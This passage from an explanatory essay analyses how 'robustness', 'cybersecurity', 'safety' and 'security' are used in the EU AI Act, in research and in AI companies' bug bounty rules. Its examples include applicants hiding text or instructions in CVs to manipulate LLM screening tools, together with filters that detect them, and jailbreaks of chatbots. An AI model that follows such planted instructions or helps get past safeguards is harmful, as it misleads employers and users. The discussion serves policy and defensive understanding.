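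Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act uses "robustness" when the cause of a problem is unintended and "cybersecurity" when it is deliberate. On this reading, adversarial robustness is legally part of cybersecurity, and they think resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules, is too. They call this distinction a simple heuristic and admit that both words can also refer to other things. Nobody has had to apply Article 15 to a recruitment tool yet, because the duties were postponed and have not begun.

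Other writers on the Act divide the subject differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, uses "robustness" in its discussion of Article 15 to mean a system's ability to keep working when people try to subvert its safeguards. According to a footnote, it discusses non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts both gradual changes in data and adversarial attacks under "technical robustness". *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as stability in performance, safety and security, which is broader than either paragraph.

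The difference matters when a company assembles its evidence. A researcher may file a report on hidden text under 15(4) because its title contains the word "robustness". If nobody has tested the new form, the 15(4) folder then contains a report but no evidence about faults. A reviewer will notice the mistake if they read the report, but not if they only check that the folder contains a document.

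### How much is enough

The required level also varies within Article 15. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and 15(5) requires only that they be "resilient" to attacks, using technical solutions that suit the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the first two by treating "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as what that principle requires for faults.

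On this reading, the duty is stricter for faults than for attacks. They argue that a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over strangers, and that nobody can foresee every attack. For the screening tool, the company would have to work harder on the 8-point gap than on the 45-point one. A security engineer who reasons from the worst case may think this is the wrong way round.

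The requirement to make a system "as resilient as possible" has limits. Providers may take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the Act's requirements against one another, and accept some residual risk. The balancing can be difficult. Some researchers have found that training a model to withstand attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, while others think a model can be both robust and accurate. The company still has no numerical threshold to meet. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues observe that words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" are not tied to technical requirements, so providers have to devise a strategy and justify it themselves.

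"Consistently" is just as open to interpretation. Nolte and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure consistency as low variance in a score over time. But a tool that is right 60% of the time every month has lower variance than one that moves between 75% and 85%, even though employers would prefer the second.

Article 15(4) requires providers to take both technical measures and organisational ones, such as training recruiters to question a strange ranking, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical measures. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks, though employers that use the system have their own duty to take both kinds.

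### Systems, models and certificates

Researchers mostly measure models, but Article 15 applies to systems. Nolte and colleagues read it as requiring the provider to assess each component, including the model, and then combine the results into a judgement about the whole. The screening tool could therefore be more or less robust than its model. If the company adds a filter that removes text a human reader can't see before it reaches the model, the model's score on manipulated CVs stays at 35%, but the system's score may hardly fall. If the upload page loses part of each CV, the system does worse than the model alone.

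*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes two such filters, both in use at the recruitment software company hireEZ. The first looks for text with suspicious visual properties, such as a colour that matches the background, and asks a language model about only those passages. It takes 1.35 seconds per CV, and about 86% of the CVs it flags contain deliberate hidden text. The second compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it. About 93% of the CVs it flags contain deliberate hidden text, but it takes 25 seconds per CV and costs 134 times as much. Neither filter makes the screening model itself more robust, and a false alarm could lose an honest applicant an interview.

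The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defined cybersecurity and set up a certification scheme. Nolte and colleagues explain that its definition covers anything that could harm networks, information systems and their users, whether or not somebody intends it. The AI Act uses the word only for deliberate attacks. Yet under its Article 42(2), a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A security engineer may therefore use "certified" in the broad sense of the 2019 law, while a lawyer takes it to mean that the system meets the narrower requirements of Article 15(5). The condition on coverage prevents this misunderstanding only if somebody compares the certificate's scope with the list of attacks in 15(5).

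The AI Act also offers a route to compliance through the EU's cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements. For this route, the legislators did mention attacks on AI, asking in recital 77 that the assessment consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, aren't strictly binding, but the EU's highest court gives them great weight.

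Many hiring tools run on a large language model from another company. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found no matching requirement for non-adversarial robustness, so the model's provider has no explicit duty to keep performance stable when data shift. The company selling the hiring tool has to manage that risk, even if it can't see inside the model. The legislators seem to have meant the same thing by "adequate" and "appropriate", since the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both.

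### How attacks moved to cybersecurity

The AI Act's requirements build on ethics guidelines that an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The group's principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience to attack, and machine learning researchers use "robustness" in a similar way. Nolte and colleagues note that the principle did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 white paper still placed resilience to attacks under "robustness and accuracy". Its first draft of the Act, in 2021, was the first official document to distinguish accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it assigned attacks to cybersecurity.

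The final law still has a trace of the older usage in recital 27, which refers to the 2019 guidelines and describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues think this is a leftover from the drafting. A researcher who starts with recital 27 will conclude that robustness includes resilience against attacks, but a lawyer who starts with Article 15 will conclude the opposite.

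The sequence shows when the meaning changed but not why. The drafters may have wanted to fit the Act to existing cybersecurity law, to leave attacks to the authorities that already dealt with them, or to have tidier headings. Only the working papers behind the draft could show whether the change came from a conflict over jurisdiction or an editor's decision.

### What attackers actually do

Security engineers also complain that real attackers seldom use the perturbations that researchers study. Many published attacks change an image imperceptibly, or search automatically for a string of characters, often nonsense to a human reader, that steers a model. Real attackers usually prefer an easy method that works.

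In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford University programme held a workshop for people working in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity, along with lawyers and officials. Most participants agreed that the two fields should collaborate more closely, and that organisations using AI should share information to understand the threat. They also advised adversarial machine learning researchers to consult people working on "AI bias and robustness". That wording treats robustness as separate from adversarial machine learning, much as the European Commission had done in its 2021 draft.

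At the time there was little systematic evidence about attacks on deployed language models, and for some years afterwards the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Users manipulated Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, and in 2025 some researchers hid instructions in their papers to influence peer review. Zhang and colleagues then examined 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, some dating from 2019. Their detector found hidden text that looked deliberate in 2,030 of them, about 1%. In the data set covering the longest period, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

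More than 90% of these CVs contained no instructions to the model. The applicants hid lists of skills or descriptions of experience, some of them in 2019, before screening with language models was common. Zhang and colleagues infer that these applicants were trying to influence older software that searched CVs for keywords.

Research on hidden instructions had left defenders poorly prepared for hidden text in CVs. Zhang and colleagues tested three general detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained confirmed hidden text. Two detectors found 5 and 7 of the 100, and the third found 87 but also flagged almost every CV without hidden text. The comparison favours Zhang and colleagues' own two filters, because they chose the 100 from CVs that both filters had flagged. Even so, the poor results are a reason for caution about relying on a general detector.

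The study counts attempts, not applicants who got an interview as a result, and it can't count tricks that the filter missed. Most of the hidden instructions it found followed strategies that earlier papers had only described in theory, so an attack that exists only in a laboratory may reach job applications a few years later. A company that tested only against today's common tricks would be unprepared for such an attack.

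### Is an applicant an "unauthorised third party"?

Article 15(5) protects against unauthorised third parties, but an applicant who hides text in a CV is a doubtful example. The employer asked for the CV, and the applicant has permission to use the upload page, doesn't break into anything, and may have the skills listed in the hidden text. In computer security, an unauthorised person is often someone without a login, such as a thief trying to steal applicants' home addresses.

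The stronger reading is that "unauthorised" applies to what the person does to the system's output. The employer authorised the applicant to submit a CV, but nobody authorised them to change how the tool scores it. Article 15(5) also names inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, and the people who send such inputs often have permission to send something. If that permission excluded them from the paragraph, this part of the list would cover very little. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same reading without arguing for it. The paper turns the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools, developed with a bank's compliance and software teams, and puts the question about "white-fonting" (hiding text in the background colour) in the cybersecurity part.

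The company would gain little by arguing that the applicant isn't an unauthorised third party. The hidden text would then look like an inconsistency caused by the system's interaction with people, which 15(4) covers, and the system would have to be "as resilient as possible" instead of "resilient".

The type of hidden text also affects which duties apply. Article 15(5) has special rules for "AI-specific vulnerabilities" but doesn't define a vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues borrow a standard security definition, a weakness that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. They propose calling a vulnerability AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a rule-based program would remove it. A hidden instruction to rate the candidate highly passes this test because a keyword filter would ignore it, but a hidden list of skills fails because it would fool the filter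 too. By this test, most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found would fall under only the general duty to resist attacks.

A company may also be unable to tell from a CV whether hidden text is accidental or deliberate. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 CVs that only the cheaper filter had flagged, 40 contained no deliberate manipulation. Typically, the filter had picked up decorative text in the background colour or watermark fragments left by conversion software. A watermark fragment that changes an applicant's score is a fault under 15(4), while a hidden list of skills that changes it is an attack under 15(5).

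*ResumeShield* defines the vulnerability as applicants' text reaching the channel through which the model receives its instructions, and treats every way of hiding text as a means of delivery. Under this definition, the weakness exists before anyone exploits it, and security engineers can fix it without judging any applicant's motives.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues think no general definition will be enough, because robustness depends on what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and what it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. For example, attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

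Their main illustration compares two published studies of similar AI models that detect disease in medical images. One team trained a model to recognise kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American X-rays. Both measured how well the model separated ill from healthy patients before and after the images changed. Both could report a result on "robustness", but the kidney result doesn't show how well a model works on a new population, nor the tuberculosis result how well it withstands an attack.

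Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set shared principles and terms, and standards for each field, such as healthcare, would list the changes a system is likely to encounter there. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks. Providers could add their own methods and experience to it, which would keep guidance current while committees work. The only harmonised standard for high-risk AI published by October 2026 covers quality management, according to the European Parliament, so providers still have no harmonised standard for robustness.

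The proposal is untested, and the comparison of the two studies supports it less than it seems to, because it shows that the two teams chose different tests but not that the tests they left out were irrelevant. A security engineer might object that someone could tamper with a chest X-ray, perhaps to support an insurance claim. A provider that decides which changes are relevant can also leave out the ones its product handles badly. Tamponi and colleagues want the standards for each field to limit such arbitrary choices, but whether they do would depend on who writes the lists.

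Their two questions are useful even without new standards. The company could replace its claim that the tool is robust with this one: "When a customer changes the layout of its form, the tool still recommends at least 55 of every 100 suitable applicants." The lawyer, the security engineer and the researcher would all know what finding would disprove this, and could all see that it doesn't mention hidden text.

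### Has the word misled a decision?

If the company's compliance file contains the sentence "The tool is robust", the three professions would check it differently. The researcher would measure performance gaps, perhaps with both kinds of altered data. The security engineer would try to get an unsuitable CV recommended. The lawyer would look for evidence that the system copes with faults, and would expect another heading to cover attacks.

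Whether they know this is harder to establish. People who publish on Article 15 often do, as the footnote in *Regulating AI Agents* shows, but they are a poor guide to software company staff, who have less reason to compare definitions. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how providers apply the Act because it is too new. Emails and minutes from the first compliance reviews would be better evidence than published papers.

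In many reviews the difference wouldn't affect the decision. Article 15 covers both faults and attacks, so a company that works through it paragraph by paragraph has to consider both, whatever it calls them. The questions from Punzi and colleagues would lead the company to examine both the new form and the hidden text.

The danger is greater when people rely on a document instead of the test. Suppose the company holds a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act that covers only its servers and stored files. As with the sentence on residual risk, each expert could assume that somebody else had dealt with hidden text. The researcher could assume this because attacks are legally a cybersecurity matter, and the security engineer because the file contains a report on "robustness". The lawyer would approve the release because of the two documents, but would have asked for the missing test if they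 had read the certificate's scope.

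## Safety and security

Article 15 of the EU AI Act separates unintended faults from deliberate attacks. People who work on AI often use "safety" and "security" for a similar distinction, but they disagree about where to draw it, and "safety" alone has at least four established meanings. Suppose a pharmacy adds a chatbot to its website to answer questions about medicines, and the launch review file contains the sentence "The chatbot is safe."

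### Four meanings of "safety"

Engineers who work on cars, trains and medical devices follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable (Zhao 2026, *此安全非彼安全*, also available in English as *Not All anquan Is the Same*). The guide defines risk as the EU AI Act does, so a safe product can still hurt people if it does so rarely or mildly enough. A product can also be unsafe when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, which Zhao cites, covers cars whose parts all work as designed but whose sensors or software can't cope with road conditions. An engineer reviewing the pharmacy's chatbot would estimate how often it gives a wrong dose and how much harm that would do.

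Machine learning researchers often call a language model safe if it does what its developers intend and refuses harmful requests. Developers work towards this by training the model on human judgements of its answers and by filtering its inputs and outputs. The pharmacy's chatbot counts as safe in this sense if it declines to explain how to poison somebody, but it could still give customers wrong doses.

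A third meaning of "safety" is preventing catastrophe. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces it to discussions from the mid-2000s about how to control hypothetical machines more capable than people. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents to show how far this is from the everyday meaning. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights uses "safety" for preventing unintended harm in normal use, including discrimination. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Somebody who uses "safety" in the bill's sense would care less about the pharmacy's wrong doses than about what other people could do with the underlying model.

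In product liability law, responsibility for an injury caused by a product generally depends on whether the product was defective. American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect: a mistake in manufacture, a dangerous design, and a missing or inadequate warning. Kitchen knives injure many people without being defective. A lawyer for an injured customer would look for a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury, such as one that passes every question about doses to a pharmacist.

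### Which way the harm goes

Zhao takes the distinction between safety and security from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to justify trust in critical systems. Safety is about the harm a system may do to its environment, and security is about the harm the environment may do to the system. A wrong dose is a safety problem, and a thief reading customers' conversations is a security problem. Qi and colleagues describe the two fields in almost the same terms.

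Zhao doesn't offer this as a complete definition, and points out that one kind of problem can turn into the other. An attacker who breaks into a train's control system may disable its brakes. An emergency maintenance password, added for safety, may let an attacker in.

The formula is harder to apply when an authorized user misuses the system. Suppose a customer logs in to the pharmacy's website and persuades the chatbot to explain how to poison a relative. The customer has stolen no data and the service still works. The harm would fall on someone outside the system, so under the formula this is a safety problem. But the customer set out to defeat the pharmacy's rules, and most security engineers would call that an attack.

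Qi and colleagues treat the model's refusals as something to protect. Their example is a well-known criticism that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. A security researcher can accept this and still call the jailbreak a security failure, because somebody got past a guardrail the company built. Qi and colleagues think the guardrail is worth studying separately from the harm because later models will be able to do more damage once somebody gets past it.

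Lin and colleagues prefer to divide the fields by intent, and illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If noise on the line might corrupt the message, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which Bob can recalculate to detect the error. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who deliberately changes the message and calculates a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's change, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They classify deliberately bypassing a model's safety filters as a security issue.

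Their definitions leave a gap, though. Suppose the customer, without using any tricks, asks for a letter that will persuade elderly people to send money, and the chatbot writes it. The customer intended the harm, but nobody attacked the system. Lin and colleagues could call this a safety problem because the developer did not intend the harm, but by that standard every successful attack would be a safety problem too, since developers don't intend the results of attacks either.

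Both approaches also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. The CV-screening system, as its customers experience it, includes the recruiter, so when the recruiter uses a login to raise a friend's score, the attack doesn't come from the environment. Zhao's longer description of security avoids this problem by including internal threats.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

AI companies have to settle these questions when they run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Someone at the company has to triage the reports, deciding what each one is and who should deal with it. The most disputed cases are jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a typical prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page or document, and an AI system reading it for someone else follows it as an instruction.

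Google has explained in the most detail why it leaves jailbreaks out of its bug bounty. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, give three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it's hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, which would make a complete fix impossible. Reports about language models are hard to check in any case, because the same input can produce different answers. A reviewer who can't reproduce a problem can't tell whether the report is wrong or the problem appears only once in a hundred attempts.

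Google opened a separate bug bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", but pays for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data. The test is apparently whether the flaw affects somebody else. Microsoft's late 2024 rules for its Copilot assistant used a similar test, and normally gave no reward for prompt injection that affected only the attacker.

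In March, OpenAI opened a second bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Many security engineers would consider this a security flaw, since it has an attacker, a victim and stolen data. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

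Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays for some jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of requests. To qualify, the jailbreak must reveal detailed and harmful information related to biological threats.

| Company | Attack through the AI on another user | Jailbreak in the reporter's own session |
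|---|---|---|
| Google (2025) | Up to $20,000, depending on the effect on the victim | No reward; Google asks for a report through the product's feedback function |
| Microsoft (late 2024) | $4,000 to $30,000 if the flaw is serious | Normally no reward |
| OpenAI (2026) | In the safety bounty, if the attack works at least half the time | Excluded, apart from private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned in its 2025 security policy | Up to $35,000 if universal and related to biological threats |

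According to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), which compares seven companies, Meta limits its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as the extraction of training data, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has none.

The meaning of "vulnerability" can vary even within one company. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) applies to technical flaws in websites and other systems, excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses", and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks. Yet the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines a universal jailbreak as a vulnerability, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks and separate instructions for security flaws.

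### What the label changes

Whether a problem is labelled safety or security affects which team owns it and how it is likely to be fixed. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google wants complaints about content to come through the product's feedback function because it records the context and the model version. Google's AI safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model, which takes time. A security team that finds a misconfigured server can usually correct it. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, depending on scope and ownership.

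Security bugs can also pay more than jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI pays up to that amount for exceptional critical findings, nearly five times Anthropic's maximum for a jailbreak. The two amounts come from different companies and are for flaws that cause different damage, so they don't show that either company undervalues safety. But someone who can look for either kind of flaw has a financial reason to look for security bugs.

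Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but it makes no comparable promise for jailbreak reports, which go to a separate address. In May 2026 Anthropic moved its security reports to a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne.

Security and safety programmes differ most in their rules on publication. Anthropic's security policy supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. Members of its jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the company's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. A reasonable argument for this is that a technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. It also means the public learns less about failures of the safeguards than about failures of the website. *The potential value of AI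 safety bug bounty programs*, an online essay, lists similar restrictions at OpenAI. One biological-risk bounty there covered a single model in a single product, required an application and a non-disclosure agreement, and ran for about three months.

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that nearly everyone considers undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do concrete harm, and that has a feasible technical fix. This includes universal jailbreaks. For these vulnerabilities, Transluce usually tells the developer first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing. It calls most other problems, such as flattery, manipulation or bad responses to a mental health crisis, "behavioral flaws", and decides case by case whether to warn the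 developer. It reasons that secrecy may not help when no quick fix exists, and that public knowledge can help people choose a safer product.

Google and OpenAI also use a safety argument to decide what their programmes exclude, judging how much harm an answer adds. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful answers if the information was already available online, and OpenAI doesn't reward jailbreaks that produce information anyone can find with a search engine. Qi and colleagues' security researcher would reply that the guardrail failed whatever the answer contained.

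Companies mean different things by "vulnerability" in these rules, and the meaning clearly affects payment and publication. It is much less clear that the difference misleads anyone. The companies publish their rules, and Brown and Jaycox report that researchers who disagreed kept asking Google to widen its scope, so they evidently understood the existing one. Cost, the difficulty of judging reports, and the division of work between teams explain the exclusions better than a misunderstanding does.

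A customer who doesn't know the vendor's rules could still be misled. Suppose the pharmacy asks its chatbot vendor whether the chatbot has any known open vulnerabilities, and the vendor's security team says no. The answer is true by the team's own rules, which classify 30 unresolved jailbreaks as content issues rather than vulnerabilities. If the pharmacy's lawyer thinks the answer covers jailbreaks, the two sides will wrongly believe they agree, and the decision to launch may depend on that mistake.

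### Safety and defects in court

Misuse by the person typing is also an issue in lawsuits over injuries and deaths connected with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk with invented characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

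A machine learning team reviewing the same conversations would probably start with what the model wrote, because in their field a safe model is one that gives acceptable answers. The judge's distinction directs attention to the rest of the system, including the sign-up page, so a company could improve the model's answers considerably and still have the defect alleged in the claim.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California state court, claiming, among other things, that ChatGPT's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the teenager had misused the product and that its terms forbid users to bypass its safeguards. Under product liability law, misuse generally helps a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. A company that pays researchers to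 find jailbreaks, or trains its model to resist them, will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen them. By the end of January 2026, the lawsuit had not produced a jury verdict on defect.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive brings safety and security closer together. It covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A security flaw can therefore make a product legally defective, even though the engineers who fix it might not call it a safety problem.

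False agreement is a greater danger inside a company, before anyone sues, than in a lawsuit. Opposing parties seldom suffer from it because each has lawyers looking for the other's meaning. For example, a researcher's test report might state that 2% of a chatbot's answers were "unsafe", meaning that they broke the company's content rules, in some cases by being rude. Two years later, an injured user's lawyer could present the report as proof that the company knew of a defect. If the company's lawyer had read the report before the release, they could have had "unsafe" defined in one sentence, which would have made that argument much weaker.

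### Two institutes change their names

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first international AI Safety Summit, to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and made national security and criminal misuse central to its work. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

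Under Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, nearly all of these are safety problems. An AI system that helps a criminal make a weapon harms its environment, even if nobody attacks the system. "Security" in the institute's name means the security of the country and its people, but a security engineer might take it to mean protecting models from thieves.

In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published the same month, specialists discussed what work the institute might drop. A narrow definition of safety could exclude bias in automated decisions, while Dane Sherrets of the bug bounty company HackerOne thought work on preventing AI-generated images of child abuse appeared to be continuing. In July 2025 the renamed institute also launched a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The institute therefore continued to work on two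 of the four meanings of safety, the well-behaved model and the prevention of catastrophe, under the name "security".

The US government went further in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Both governments dropped "safety" from the name but kept much of the same testing, so the names are a poor guide to the work.

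Misunderstanding doesn't explain either change. Qi and colleagues mention that a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee had argued over the scope of "AI safety" by 2024, with some members objecting to a wide definition and others insisting on one, so the participants knew they disagreed. Axios also reports that in February 2025 both countries declined to sign an international declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, and that Vice President JD Vance wanted growth to take priority over safety regulation. The politicians apparently understood the wide meaning of "AI safety" and didn't want it.

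Wang had argued some months earlier that "AI safety" was a boundary object. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the word for matters as different as civil rights, labour disruption and the monitoring of model training by foreign actors, so groups that disagreed about the main danger could all support it. Wang also quotes Vice President Kamala Harris, who asked at the 2023 summit whether a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit photographs would not find that existential. Like many uses of the concept, Wang's account is stronger on the word's flexibility than on the groups' daily work with it. But it helps explain what happened next, because the breadth that attracted supporters also let a new government remove part of the word's meaning without arguing against safety as a whole.

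### One word for both

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, so Britain's AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute it became have the same name in the usual Chinese translation. The word appears in the standard names for functional safety, information security and cybersecurity, and in the titles of China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering, proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*) for security in new papers, textbooks and engineering documents.

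The problem, according to Zhao, is that Chinese researchers have to explain the difference between safety and security each time, not that they fail to understand it. Titles, search terms, checklists and database fields therefore can't record it. Zhao's example is a self-driving car whose safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, states that the designers have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could still get round the check on software updates and install one that changes when the car reacts to an obstacle. If the review documents call this an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check only whether the hazard analysis is complete, and never ask for a threat model or for evidence about the update check.

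*Anbao* is already used in public affairs to mean protection. China's embassy in Peru, for instance, uses it for a joint arrangement with the Peruvian police to protect Chinese people and companies. Zhao rejects 安防 (*anfang*) because many people associate it with burglar alarms and video surveillance, and rejects the word for confidentiality because it leaves out integrity and availability.

Zhao considers three objections and finds the strongest to be that nobody can change established usage, since laws, standards, textbooks and professional qualifications all contain the old terms. Zhao would leave those terms in place and ask authors to give the official term first, with the proposed one beside it. Zhao also sees this entrenchment as a reason to hurry, because a vague category in a form or database keeps causing trouble even after the people discussing it have understood it.

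The second objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao answers that "firewall" came from building and "sandbox" from children's play, and that a word with public connotations suits a field that now protects cars and factories. The third objection is that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. Zhao compares them to the causes and symptoms of a disease, which doctors distinguish although they are closely connected.

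The answer to the first objection leaves a practical difficulty. While some authors follow the proposal and others don't, a reader who meets *anquan* in a new document can't tell whether it means safety alone or both safety and security. Zhao recommends giving the English terms in brackets at first use, which would help in a paper but not in a narrow database column.

English has long had separate words for safety and security, yet OpenAI's safety programme still accepts attacks that many engineers would call security flaws. This is some evidence that a second word helps only so much. It lets people argue about the boundary, but it doesn't settle whether a jailbreak is a safety or a security problem.

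Zhao bases the argument that *anquan* does harm on the invented car and on research about how classifications shape organisations, but cites no review in which people approved a product because they misunderstood the word. On the three questions, it is plausible that the groups would understand an *anquan* claim differently, but it is unclear whether they would fail to notice or whether a decision has ever depended on the difference. Minutes from Chinese car or medical-device reviews might answer the last two questions, particularly if they record someone asking which kind of *anquan* a sentence meant.

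### Separate or merge?

Lin and colleagues want a clear boundary between safety and security because each needs its own methods, as with Alice's checksum. A car may be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack, and a medical AI may keep its data secure while giving worse advice to some patients. A funder or regulator who treats safety and security as one problem may pay for the wrong kind of work.

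Qi and colleagues add that the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests may prevent a good deal of accidental harm even if attackers can bypass them. Critics sometimes take such attacks as evidence that these measures are worthless. The pharmacy's filter needs separate scores for honest customers and for people trying to defeat it, as the CV-screening tool does for ordinary and manipulated applications.

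The case for bringing the fields together starts from problems like jailbreaks, which don't belong entirely to either field. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in the Axios article against sorting problems rigidly into types. Advocates of "security-informed safety", a school of engineering that Zhao discusses, have the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Britain's National Protective Security Authority likewise regards a safety case as incomplete if it ignores security. Zhao accepts all this but still treats safety and security as different properties, taking the slogan to mean only that a security flaw can defeat an argument about safety.

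Separate teams can also undo each other's work. Lin and colleagues observe that publishing more about how a model works helps people find its faults but also helps attackers, and that training a model hard against attacks may make it less fair as well as less accurate. Neither team can settle these conflicts alone, because each would be judging harm to the other's work.

Older industries separated safety from security and then had to reconnect them. Qi and colleagues note that countries negotiated nuclear safety, which aims to prevent accidents, separately from nuclear security, which aims to stop malicious people. They add that the International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested closer collaboration between the two. Zhao describes a compromise by the engineers Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, in which each group does its own work and exchanges specified information at set points. Johnson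 and Kelly attribute much of the difficulty of connecting the fields to differences in procedures, information, language and professional philosophy.

Qi and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case of false agreement. Some academics call for "AI safety" regulation and assume that this includes security. Policymakers who are used to separating the two write rules about accidents only, and so leave out attacks without anyone having decided to. This fits all three conditions, but nobody has documented it happening. The closest real example they give is a US National Science Foundation research programme on safe learning systems, which excludes work on defending those systems against adversaries. The narrow meaning of "safety" is therefore in use in government, but the foundation stated the exclusion in its call for proposals, so an applicant who read it could not have been misled.

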